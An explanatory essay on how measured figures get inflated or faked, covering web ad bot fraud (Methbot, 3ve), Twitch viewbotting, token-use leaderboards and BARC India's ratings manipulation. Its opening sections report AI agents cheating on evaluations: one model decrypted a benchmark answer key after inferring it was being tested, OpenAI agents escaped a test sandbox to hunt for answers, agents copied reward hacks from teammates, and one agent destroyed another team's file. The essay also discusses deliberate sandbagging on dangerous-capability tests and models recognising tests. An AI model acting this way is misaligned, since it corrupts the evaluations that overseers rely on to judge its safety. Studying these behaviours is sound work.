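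Claude Opus 4.6 cheated by looking up answers on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. After ordinary searches failed, it inferred that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and decrypted the answer key. Heidari and colleagues cite a count of two successes and 16 further attempts. Two questions are only 0.16% of the benchmark, far too few to matter to the score. In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

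Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When agents saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If agents can share work during an evaluation, their scores may therefore reflect cheating copied from a single agent.

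The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares cheating rates for 20 models by averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
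|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck. Smaller differences, such as that between 4.1% and 8.0%, are less certain because there are only 25 scenarios, and always cheating on one or two of them can move a model's average by several points. Google's models appear both near the top and at the bottom, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

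These rates come from scenarios involving ordinary jobs, such as freeing up space in a shared file store, where one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. They don't estimate how much cheating inflates benchmark scores. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but a model might still recognise them as tests. A low rate could therefore mean that the model is usually honest, or that it behaved well because it recognised a test.

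### Low scores on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a low score can spare the developer expensive precautions or a delayed launch. A developer might train a model to fail such a test, or a model might fail on purpose without being asked to. In *AI Sandbagging* (2025), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues got models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on general questions. Their experiments show that models can fail selectively, but don't establish how often this happens.

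Broadcasters almost always want a higher number. Advertisers would pay less if the number were lower, but they don't make the programmes. Ratings companies have therefore designed their checks mainly to catch inflated figures. Such checks would not catch an AI model that sandbags, or deliberately scores below its ability.

Faking failure is also easier than faking success, because any model can give wrong answers, while a high score requires either ability or a way to cheat. A clumsy attempt might show up in the statistics. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 12 would be about three standard deviations too low, which suggests that the model could identify many of the correct answers and avoided them. A deliberate score of 25, however, would be indistinguishable from guessing.

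### Surprise tests and constant measurement

A station can't tell from an ordinary week whether its audience is being measured. If Nielsen had chosen the weeks at random and kept them secret, a station would have had to run contests all year to be sure of covering the measured ones. Keeping the date secret isn't enough when testing a model, because the model infers from the task itself that it is being tested. The evaluator also has to hide the purpose of the test.

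More realistic tests can reduce h, the share of tests that a model recognises. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for this purpose. However, the setting may matter less than the request. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that encouraged a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated measurable awareness, even in capable models. This is encouraging because the change takes little effort, but newer models are better at telling tests from real use, so a convincing test may not stay convincing for long.

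The closest equivalent of continuous metering is to measure models in real use. If evaluators examine a random selection of ordinary conversations, a model has no special test to detect. Real use also supplies more conversations, which makes rare behaviour easier to find. If something never happens in n independent conversations, its true rate is probably below 3/n. A test with 1,000 runs and no incidents is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million conversations. Three million conversations without an incident would lower that limit to one in a million.

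Real use has no answer key, and examining it raises privacy concerns. Data from real use also comes too late to help decide whether to release a model. And people rarely ask for help with a biological weapon, so ordinary conversations reveal little about whether a model could provide it. Sweeps were easier to replace because advertisers want to measure ordinary viewing, which happens every week.

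Uncertainty about which tasks are tests can still expose a model that sandbags. If a model with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 failed whenever it suspected a test, it would also fail a fifth of its real users, who would soon notice if the task were programming. Weapons tasks have hardly any legitimate users who could notice, and the subject alone may make a model suspect a test.

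## Bots and inflated usage figures

Software can inflate a website's audience by generating visits. Web measurement mostly counts every visit instead of projecting from a panel, so a fraudster doesn't have to find secret panel homes or influence anyone's behaviour. Each false visit adds as much to the total as a real one. The advertising trade uses the term "invalid traffic" for visits, views or clicks that do not come from a real person with a real interest.

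### Who earns from a false view

Website owners earn money by showing ads, but an advertiser seldom deals with them directly. Its agency uses a buying platform, which bids in an automated auction to show an ad to one visitor. The money then passes through an exchange, and perhaps several advertising networks, before it reaches the site. Most of these companies keep a share.

Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for a thousand views, of which intermediaries keep $4 and the site owner gets $6, whether the visitors are people or bots. If a thousand bot visits cost $1, the owner makes $5 by buying them. The intermediaries earn their $4 from bot views as well, so they have less reason than the advertiser to look for bots, although a reputation for fraud would lose them customers.

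The cheapest source of false visits is an automated browser on a rented server, which loads pages, scrolls and clicks. It is easier to detect because its internet address belongs to a datacentre, and few real readers browse from one. Infected home computers avoid this problem because their addresses belong to ordinary households. A phone farm uses racks of real phones, operated by software or low-paid workers, so a filter that looks for fake devices will not detect them.

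Bots can earn royalties as well as advertising money. A North Carolina musician admitted scheming to steal $8 million in streaming royalties with fake accounts and AI-generated songs, and a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to Law360's *Musician Gets 18 Mos. For $8M AI-Streaming 'Bot Farm' Scam*. A large supply of songs helps with this kind of fraud because the fraudster can spread the plays so thinly that no single song stands out.

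### Methbot and 3ve

Between September 2014 and December 2016, a Russian named Aleksandr Zhukov ran an advertising network called Media Methane. Other networks paid it to place ads, mainly video ads, on websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers and had them load the ads on blank pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*). The servers reported these pages as belonging to more than 6,000 real publishers, including the New York Times.

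This scheme, known as Methbot, imitated human users. Its servers faked mouse movements, stopped videos halfway, accepted cookies and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses, about 380 for each server, and registered them in the names of major American internet providers, so anyone who looked up an address would have thought it belonged to a home or an office.

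Businesses paid more than $7 million for ads that nobody saw. Zhukov kept 75% of the scheme's proceeds, or more than $4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of about $6.4 million. Other companies in the chain may have kept the rest of what the businesses paid. A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, and in November a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493.

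The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison* gives a much larger estimate of Methbot's income, $3 million to $5 million a day at one point in 2016. At that rate, the scheme would have taken less than three days to earn the $7 million that prosecutors attributed to more than two years. The higher estimate probably comes from multiplying the number of ad requests by a typical price, but not every request leads to a payment. Prosecutors count only losses they can prove, so the true figure may be somewhat above $7 million.

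The organisers of the second scheme, 3ve, had access to more than 1.7 million infected computers between December 2015 and October 2018. Hidden browsers on these machines loaded ads on fabricated pages without the owners' knowledge. The organisers' servers also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*).

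Businesses paid more than $29 million for 3ve's false views, or about $17 per infected computer over nearly three years. Two Kazakh citizens, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty in September 2019 and faced maximum sentences of 42 and 40 years. Ovsyannikov, who led the scheme, agreed to forfeit Swiss bank accounts containing more than $8 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*). He had also helped Methbot's operators disguise their servers.

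Such prosecutions are rare. DoubleVerify (2025), which sells fraud detection and gave evidence against Zhukov, calls his conviction one of the few successful prosecutions of a digital ad fraudster.

### Fake viewers on Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming site owned by Amazon, shows how many people are watching each channel. A streamer with a higher number can attract more sponsors, and more real viewers, since people tend to click on channels that look popular. Viewbotting means using bots to inflate this number. Fortune (2023) described a cottage industry of sellers, such as ViewBots and TwitchBoost, that charge one-time or subscription fees for fake viewers.

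In July 2025 Twitch announced that it had become much better at identifying viewbots, Tubefilter reported. On 22 August, viewing across the site was 24% lower than a week earlier, and two days later it was 23% lower, according to PPC Land. An analyst writing for tos.gg later put the lasting drop at about 10%.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how many viewers had been fake. Holidays, game releases and big events also change viewership from one week to the next. The partial recovery could mean that Twitch removed some real viewers by mistake and then restored them, or that the sellers found a way around the new filter. Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that sellers respond quickly to each update and that detection has to be precise to avoid misclassifying real viewers, according to Net Influencer.

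In May 2026 Twitch CEO Dan Clancy announced a new penalty for persistent viewbotting. Engadget's *Twitch has new penalties for streamers caught viewbotting, CEO says* reports that Twitch caps the viewer count shown on the channel for a fixed period. The cap is based on the channel's past viewing without bots, and repeat offences bring longer caps. By the end of the month, one outside observer thought about 8 of the top 250 streamers had a cap, according to GamesHub (2026).

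The cap removes the benefit of buying viewers while leaving the channel open. But anyone can send bots to any channel, so a rival could try to get a streamer capped, and the platform can't tell from the traffic who paid for it.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council is the American industry body that accredits measurement services after an audit. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic into two classes according to how hard it is to find.

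| | General | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| How a service finds it | Lists and standard checks | Analysis of several signals together, often with human investigation |
| Examples | Bots that identify themselves, known datacentre addresses, browsers that can't display images | Infected computers, click farms, false site names, hidden ads, bots posing as people |
| Duty of an accredited service | Must remove it | Removal strongly encouraged, and compulsory for figures on who the audience is |

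A general filter blocks visitors that appear on a list. It would stop a datacentre server that used its real address, but Methbot's false registrations were meant to defeat this check. As the industry learns to recognise a trick and adds it to shared lists, the trick can move from the sophisticated class to the general one.

Traffic from an infected computer is hard to filter even after a service has identified the computer, because the owner's real visits come from the same machine as the bot's. The Media Rating Council requires services to remove the bot's visits while trying to keep the owner's.

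If a service has enough information to judge only 85 of 100 ads, it must report a "decision rate" of 85% and list the other 15 as unknown. If it judges five of the 85 to be invalid, that is 5.9% of the ads it could judge, but the invalid share of all 100 could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, even if every judgment is correct. Ads shown to a bot that blocks the detection code would be listed as unknown.

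### Obvious bots that got through

Many advertisers pay for a check before they bid, so that their ads don't go to bots. In March 2025 the research company Adalytics published evidence that this check often failed. Its report *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* draws on records from three bots that had visited more than two million websites over seven years, for purposes such as archiving and security research. None was designed to commit fraud. The records included ads from thousands of brands, among them the US Navy, whose ads contained references to a DoubleVerify bot-avoidance product.

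Another detection company, Integral Ad Science (IAS), sells publishers a tool that appeared to label 17% of visits by self-declared bots as valid human traffic, though those bots had been on the industry's list since 2013. The figure was 77% for bots that did not declare themselves. The tool sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and bot.

AdExchanger reported that DoubleVerify and IAS disputed the findings. DoubleVerify argued that over 90% of the published examples came from URLScan, a security scanner that does not declare itself as a bot, so they were not the obvious bots Adalytics described. It had reviewed all 115 examples and found no sign of its own measurement in 62. It said it had correctly identified every bot in the cases where it still had full data. It also said that advertisers don't pay for ads shown to known bots, because the detection service removes those ads from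 the bill afterwards.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) supported part of this reply. The council requires filtering after an ad appears. It discourages careless filtering beforehand, because fraudsters who see which bots get no ads can learn how those bots were detected. The council also pointed out that detection companies usually only supply a warning, and that the buying platform decides whether to bid. It had not audited the IAS tool for publishers.

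These are good reasons not to blame the detection companies for every ad that reached a bot, but they don't explain why a tool would label a bot as human when it had declared itself and was on a public list. It also remains unresolved whether platforms billed advertisers for bot views. Adalytics cited advertisers' logs and invoices as evidence that they had, while AdExchanger considered it unclear. The Media Rating Council doesn't audit billing, so its accreditation can't settle this. Adalytics and its critics both had a commercial interest, since Adalytics sells analysis to advertisers and its critics sell detection.

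### Why a reported bot share misleads

A bot filter's report gives the share of traffic it flagged, which can be very different from the share that came from bots. Suppose 20 of every 100 visits come from bots, and the filter catches half of these but wrongly flags 1% of the 80 human visits. It flags 10 bot visits and 0.8 human visits, so the reported bot share is 10.8%, about half the true figure. After the site removes the flagged visits, 10 of the remaining 89.2, or 11.2%, are still from bots.

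In general, let p be the true share of bots. Let Se, the sensitivity, be the fraction of bots that the filter flags, and Sp, the specificity, the fraction of human visits that it lets through. The reported share q is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives the correction

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.108 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.098 / 0.49 = 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

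Se is rarely known. Measuring it requires visits that are known to come from bots and that resemble the bot visits in ordinary traffic. The bots a company has already caught are easier to catch than the rest, so testing its filter on them overstates its Se. Researchers can identify visits from bots they run themselves, but those bots may behave differently from criminals' bots. Any measurement also soon goes out of date, because fraudsters change their bots when a filter starts catching them.

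In the Adalytics results, the IAS tool apparently caught 83% of visits by declared bots and 23% of visits by undeclared ones. If specificity is 99%, a reported bot share of 10.8% would mean a true share of 12% at 83% sensitivity and 45% at 23% sensitivity. Both true shares are hypothetical, but a reader who sees only "10.8%" can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The error also makes comparisons between sites unfair. A site whose filter catches 90% of bots would report a bot share of 18.8% on the same traffic for which the weaker filter reported 10.8%, so the site with the better filter would look worse. A site that attracts the best-disguised bots may report the lowest share because its filter misses them.

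Published estimates also often measure different traffic. Adalytics cites a 2024 estimate by the hosting company Akamai that bots make up 42% of web traffic, while DoubleVerify says declared bots and known datacentres receive well below 1% of ads bought through automated auctions. Both could be right, because many bots visit pages without loading ads and DoubleVerify's figure leaves out bots that hide what they are. Averages can also hide bad cases. In a 2017 study by an American advertisers' association, which Adalytics also cites, 37% of one advertiser's campaign went to bots.

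### Active users and tokens

AI companies publish usage figures to persuade investors and customers that people want their products. The best known figure is active users, the number of accounts that used a product at least once in a period the company chooses. In October 2025, OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google announced 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app.

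Weekly and monthly user counts can't be compared directly. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant every week, and another 100 million use it once every four weeks, spread evenly. The assistant has 125 million weekly users and 200 million monthly users. A company that switched from reporting the weekly count to reporting the monthly one could announce 60% growth without gaining any users.

People with several accounts inflate user counts, as do bots that open accounts to collect free usage. A company can raise its count much more by adding AI to a product people already use. Google's AI summaries appear above ordinary search results, and in July 2025 the company said they had two billion monthly users. Many of those people had only wanted to search, much as the viewers of a landing page had only switched on the television. Agents that run on a schedule also complicate the definition of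 an active user, since an account may count as active every day even if its owner hasn't opened the product for a month.

A company can also invent users, as a case from outside AI shows. Charlie Javice told JPMorgan Chase that her student-finance company, Frank, had more than four million customers when it had about 300,000. She had a data scientist make up records for the rest, and the bank bought Frank for $175 million. In 2025 a jury convicted her of fraud, and a judge sentenced her to just over seven years in prison.

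Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that one token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences needs about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Google's published monthly total for all its products rose from 480 trillion tokens in spring 2025 to 1.3 quadrillion that October.

A token total can rise without any increase in users or in useful work. Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer. Agents use even more, because they often reread everything they have done so far at each step. If an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, it produces 100,000 tokens of new material but processes

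2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million.

The operator may store earlier text to reduce the computing needed to reread it, but can still include that text in the token total. Token counts measure computing work reasonably well but are a poor measure of its value.

### Staff rewarded for using tokens

In early 2026 several large technology companies measured how many tokens their employees used, and employees responded by using more. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It drew on data from more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 23 million per employee per day. The top user's 281 billion tokens would average about 108,000 a second.

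Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. At $5 per million tokens, the top user alone would have cost Meta about $1.4 million. The leaderboard went offline two days after the press reported on it. According to its notice, this was because data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily.

A Microsoft engineer told *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, about asking an AI questions already answered in the documentation, having it build features nobody intended to use, and giving it jobs that were faster to do by hand. The engineer only wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI.

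At Salesforce, employees could see an expected minimum spend and look up their colleagues' figures, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If every employee spent 5% more than last month's average, nobody would be above the new average, which would rise by 5% a month and about 80% in a year.

Amazon told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but some feared that managers watched it anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Employees reportedly ran trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon then closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. An Amazon senior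 vice-president reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026).

One argument for rewarding use is that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, as Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, observed. Meta's chief technology officer also said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But that engineer could have the same token count as one whose agent ran all night and produced nothing useful.

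Shopify seems to have handled this better. Gergely reports that it renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped, and had its head of engineering ask the heaviest users what they were doing. Those questions make padding embarrassing, but someone needs time to ask them.

Wasted tokens also inflate the figures of the companies that sell them. When Meta's employees used Claude to pad their token totals, Anthropic's usage rose, and so did its revenue if Meta paid by the token. Revenue is harder to fake than usage because somebody has to pay, but a forecast that treated this spending as lasting demand could still be too high.

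### Downloads, stars and traffic rankings

Developers of open-weight models often cite download counts. Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads over roughly the last month, counting requests for files rather than people. One company may add hundreds of downloads a day by downloading a model again each time it tests its software, while another may download it once and serve it to a million customers. A script that requested a file once a second would add about 2.6 million downloads in 30 days, unless the site recognised the repetition.

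Users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, can bookmark a software project by giving it a star. The site displays each project's total, which investors and programmers often treat as a sign of popularity. Sellers offer stars from fake accounts. Hao He of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts with little other activity and for groups that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, though some may be real, since a project that suddenly becomes famous can also gain many stars at once. Many of the projects that received them were short-lived and existed to spread malicious software, but some were AI projects. Bought stars seemed to attract real ones for only about two months.

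Traffic rankings order models or websites by how much use passes through a particular service. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, ranks models by the tokens it handles. Its ranking counts real requests but leaves out customers who buy directly from the companies that make the models. Price also affects the ranking strongly. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, several programming tools offered it free for a time, and it rose to the top. The usage was not faked, but the model ranked first partly because it was free.

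Similarweb, a market research company, estimates visits to AI websites from a sample of users and other data. Its rankings miss much of the use in phone apps or inside other companies' products. Bots can also visit an AI website as easily as any other site.

### Agents that visit for a real person

For most of the web's history, filters could treat human visitors as a rough proxy for potential customers. AI agents make that proxy less reliable. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy running shoes, and it visits twelve shops, compares prices and orders a pair. One of the shops has gained a real customer, even though no person saw any of the pages.

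When an agent identifies itself, IAS counts it as general invalid traffic, according to Digiday, so that advertisers don't pay for it. This makes sense for an image ad, which can't persuade someone who never sees it. It works less well for a shop that wants to know what share of visits lead to a sale. If 1,000 human visits produce 20 purchases and 500 agent visits produce another 20, the rate is 2% for people and 4% for agents. A shop that removes the agents' visits but keeps their purchases would calculate a rate of 4% for people (40 / 1,000), double the true rate.

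Agents can also be hard to recognise. One that works inside the user's own browser has the same IP address and cookies as the user. To a website, it may look much like 3ve's hidden browsers, which also ran on household computers. The main difference is that the computer's owner has agreed to the agent's activity, which a website can't tell from the traffic.

Standards bodies have so far done more to describe this problem than to solve it. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agents that act with a person's involvement among its "grey areas". The council expects to complete new AI standards in phases by early 2027. In May 2026, IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on how site owners can control access by AI bots and what each approach costs (PPC Land, 2026). One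 industry executive, quoted in MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules* (2026), argued that blocking all bots was no longer useful and that sites needed to distinguish helpful automation from invalid traffic.

Academic publishing has the same problem, although advertising is not involved. COUNTER, which sets the rules for counting use of online journals, used to tell publishers to exclude AI use from their counts. But researchers increasingly use AI tools to search and analyse papers, and a library that counted only human readers might cancel a journal its researchers depend on. COUNTER therefore drafted guidelines for tracking AI use on publishers' sites and invited comments until February 2026, according to NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026).

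Another approach is to have agents identify themselves in a way that others can't copy. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is designing a method for bots to sign their requests cryptographically. A website could then confirm which company operates an agent. The signature would not show whether a person had asked for the visit, so a fraudster with an account could still send a signed agent to the same page ten thousand times.

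## Detecting and removing manipulated data

A bribed panel household is harder to spot than a bot because a real household produces the viewing and the meter records it correctly. A ratings body can only look for viewing that seems unlikely and decide whether to remove it, which also gives its staff a way to change the ratings.

### Ways to check a panel

Software can compare each home's viewing with its past viewing and with that of similar homes. It might flag a family that suddenly starts leaving one small channel on for two hours every evening. According to Deccan Herald, BARC India quarantines such a home as a "vigilance issue" while staff investigate, and replaces or discards it if they find manipulation.

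Investigators can visit a home, but a family that took money has good reason to deny it. Patterns across homes may be better evidence. In Mumbai, each relationship manager looked after about 72 homes. If all 72 were honest, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest homes would flag fewer than one on average, and five or more only about once in 1,200 times. Five flags under one manager would therefore be a good reason to investigate that manager.

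A home that has just joined the panel has no viewing history to compare against. Shetty (2019), in a comment to TRAI, proposed monitoring new homes for 10 to 12 weeks before counting their data, and dropping any whose viewing looked abnormal. Someone bribing homes could evade this by waiting until the trial period ended. The rule would also drop honest families with unusual tastes, making the panel's viewing less varied than the population's.

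Telephone surveys like Hooper's provide a check from outside the panel, but they work much better for large channels than for small ones, which are the ones that profit from bribery. Suppose the panel overstates a channel's rating by half, and detecting this requires a gap of two standard errors between the panel and the survey. A channel with a true rating of 10% then requires about 144 survey answers, while one with a true rating of 0.05% requires about 32,000.

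Set-top boxes can supply samples of that size. In a million homes, the small channel would be on in about 500 at any moment, with a standard deviation of 22. That is 4.5% of the average, compared with 21% in the panel. According to TRAI, BARC India was running a trial with the cable company DEN Networks in 2020. But a box often keeps running after the family switches off the television, and one company's customers may differ from other companies' customers.

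Shetty also suggested comparing data from the box and the meter home by home. This could reveal that someone had altered the data after it left the home. It would not expose a bribe, because a bribed family has the channel on, so the box and the meter would record the same channel.

### Why most flagged homes are innocent

Suppose someone has bribed 100 of the 44,000 panel homes. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

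- bribed homes flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90
- honest homes flagged = 0.01 × 43,900 = 439
- guilty share of flagged homes = 90 / 529 ≈ 17%

Five out of six flagged homes are honest, even though the test clears 99% of honest homes, because honest homes far outnumber bribed ones. For 90% of flagged homes to be bribed, the test could wrongly flag only ten honest homes, or about one in 4,400.

A second check is more practical. If investigators visit all 529 homes, and they are as accurate as the test but make unrelated mistakes, they will flag 81 bribed homes and about four honest ones, so about 95% of the homes they remove will have been bribed. The mistakes are probably related, though, since a family with odd habits may look suspicious both in the data and in person.

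Repeating the test makes it more likely to flag an honest home. If it runs every week and its errors are independent, an honest home has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once within a year.

### Small channels with devoted viewers

Removing 439 honest homes would do little harm if they were a random 1% of the panel. But a rule that flags unusual viewing mostly removes people who watch something unusual, or watch it for a long time.

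The small channel with a 0.05% rating is on in 22 panel homes in an average minute. Suppose half of that viewing comes from 44 homes that keep it on for six hours a day, and the rest from hundreds of homes that watch briefly. A rule that deletes any home watching one channel for more than five hours a day would halve the rating to about 0.025%. Losing 44 such homes would reduce the audience of a channel with a 10% rating by only 0.25%.

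A less strict rule would keep these homes but count at most two hours a day. The small channel would still lose a third of its rating. A devotional or minority-language channel may well have an audience like this. Some respondents to TRAI's consultation complained that BARC India manually removed data it considered outliers, and that this significantly affected niche channels because few panel homes watched them.

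### Alleged changes from inside

Deleting data can change a ranking as easily as bribing panel families can. If one news channel is on in 48 panel homes and its rival in 44, removing five of the leader's homes puts the rival ahead. Deletion doesn't require finding or paying a family, and it looks like routine data cleaning.

In March 2020 BARC India hired a consultancy, Acquisory, to investigate complaints about its former managers. *Ferrari, Rolex, and TRP rigging* (Goyal, 2021) describes the resulting report. Acquisory concluded that several executives had manipulated ratings between 2016 and 2019, and that they seemed to have decided some results in advance. It listed their methods as outlier removal, a "metarule" and "channel audience control", though the emails it collected are more informative than these labels.

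In June 2017 a manager wrote that "Times Now numbers were changed, while Republic is kept the same". That August, another manager reported putting Times Now "under control" on every day but Tuesday, which "should bring it below Republic TV", and added, "Let's see after rerun." Because ratings staff were discussing their own work, "rerun" more likely meant processing the data again than, as Goyal explains it, a repeat broadcast. In an email about Telugu news, someone asked whether one channel's gain could be 25 points instead of 39.

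BARC India may have had an innocent reason to lower Times Now's figures. It was treating jumps from landing pages as outliers at the time, and its own investigators reported in July 2017 that the channel had approached panel homes. That could justify a correction, but one based on the suspicious viewing, regardless of its effect on the ranking. The August email describes the adjustment by the rank it would produce, which is hard to reconcile with an honest outlier rule.

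Some staff objected, including the head of analytics, who complained in July 2016 that the research team had been "forced" to change data, and who lost the job a month later. Acquisory submitted its report in July 2020, but according to Goyal nobody acted on it until the Mumbai police found it that December.

The police arrested Partho Dasgupta, BARC India's chief executive until October 2019, whom they accused of colluding with Republic's Arnab Goswami. Udayavani's *Arnab Goswami had conspired with BARC CEO to boost Republic TRP* reports a police claim that the ratings changes cost a rival channel Rs 431 crore between June 2017 and March 2018. The figure came from an executive of that channel, who had reason to overstate it. Republic TV called the police's press conference "bogus" and their claims "laughable", according to *Audit report confirms TRP manipulation by former BARC executives*.

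The Enforcement Directorate named no BARC India officials in its own charge sheet and considered the forensic report superficial, according to Newslaundry's *2020 TRP scam case* (2024). The charges against Dasgupta ended when the police case was withdrawn in March 2024, before any court had tested the emails at trial. The emails are good evidence that staff adjusted ratings with the ranking in mind, but they don't show that a channel paid for the adjustments.

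The Central Bureau of Investigation brought a separate case against Dasgupta's successor, Sunil Lulla. Deccan Herald reports that the agency alleges Lulla asked the head of measurement science on 29 April 2020 to "explore change" in India Today's figures for Bengaluru before they were published. The scientist replied that a change required evidence that the channel had sought household information or tried to bribe viewers or staff, and that there was no such evidence. His team nevertheless prepared two alternative sets of figures. Lulla allegedly approved one that moved India Today from second place to third, and called it a "business decision", which is not a valid reason under BARC India's manual.

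Lulla's spokesperson said the allegations were totally false and that he had followed BARC India's policies. In February 2023 a special court in Lucknow agreed to proceed on the charges, which is not a finding of guilt. The Enforcement Directorate's evidence suggested that someone was paying Mumbai homes to watch India Today that spring. If so, the remedy would have been to drop those homes, not to choose between two versions of the Bengaluru ratings.

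### Automatic rules and a record of deletions

TRAI published its recommendations on 28 April 2020, the day before Lulla's alleged instruction. It wanted BARC India to base its outlier rules on scientific study and market surveys and to apply them automatically. Staff were to avoid changing meter data by hand, and to tell the auditors if abnormal circumstances forced them to do so. TRAI also wanted BARC India to keep the original data, the deleted data and the final figures in the same format for at least a year.

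TRAI also suggested hiding channels' names and numbers from the people who collect and process the data. This would make it harder for them to favour a channel, although an experienced analyst might recognise a large one from its usual pattern. One respondent proposed recording the name of anyone who modified meter data, but TRAI did not recommend this.

These measures would make a change like the alleged one in Bengaluru much easier to prove. An auditor could run the published rules on the original data and look for differences from the published ratings. But one year is too short a time to keep the data. Acquisory began work almost three years after the 2017 emails, and by then BARC India could have deleted the data under TRAI's rule.

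Automatic rules can also favour a channel if someone chooses the threshold after seeing its effect. A briber who learns the threshold can stay below it, for example by asking homes to watch a channel for four hours when the software flags those that watch for more than five.

### Averaging several weeks

BARC India suspended ratings for news channels in October 2020, a week after the police made their accusations public. When it resumed in March 2022, it published a rolling average of the latest four weeks instead of weekly figures:

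A = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / 4,

where w₁ to w₄ are the ratings for the four weeks. If a channel bribes enough homes to raise its rating by half for one week, the average rises by only 12.5%. But that week stays in the average for four publications, so the channel gets a smaller benefit for longer. A channel that keeps paying gets the full 50% after four weeks. Families in the Mumbai case allegedly received monthly payments, and averaging would have done little against those.

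It also reduces random error less than one might expect. Four independent samples would halve the standard error, but the panel contains mostly the same homes each week. If the sampling errors of any two weeks have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the standard error by

√( (1 + 3ρ) / 4 ).

With ρ = 0.8, which is plausible for a small channel with loyal viewers, the error falls by only 8%.

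A four-week average is slow to reflect real changes in audience. If a news channel's audience doubles in election week, that week's published figure rises by only 25%, and it stays higher for three weeks after the extra viewers have gone. If a channel gains viewers by permanently improving its programmes, the published figure takes a month to show the full gain. Averaging is most useful against short spikes, such as those from a landing page bought for a few days. Similarly, averaging a model's score over repeated runs reduces the effect of luck but not the benefit of having trained on the answers.

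### Screening votes

The operator of a vote-based leaderboard can look for accounts that vote unusually often, repeat prompts or nearly always choose the same model. Removing these accounts can also exclude honest people with unusual needs. Someone who asks every question in Malayalam may nearly always choose the one model that answers well in that language, and would look much like a paid voter.

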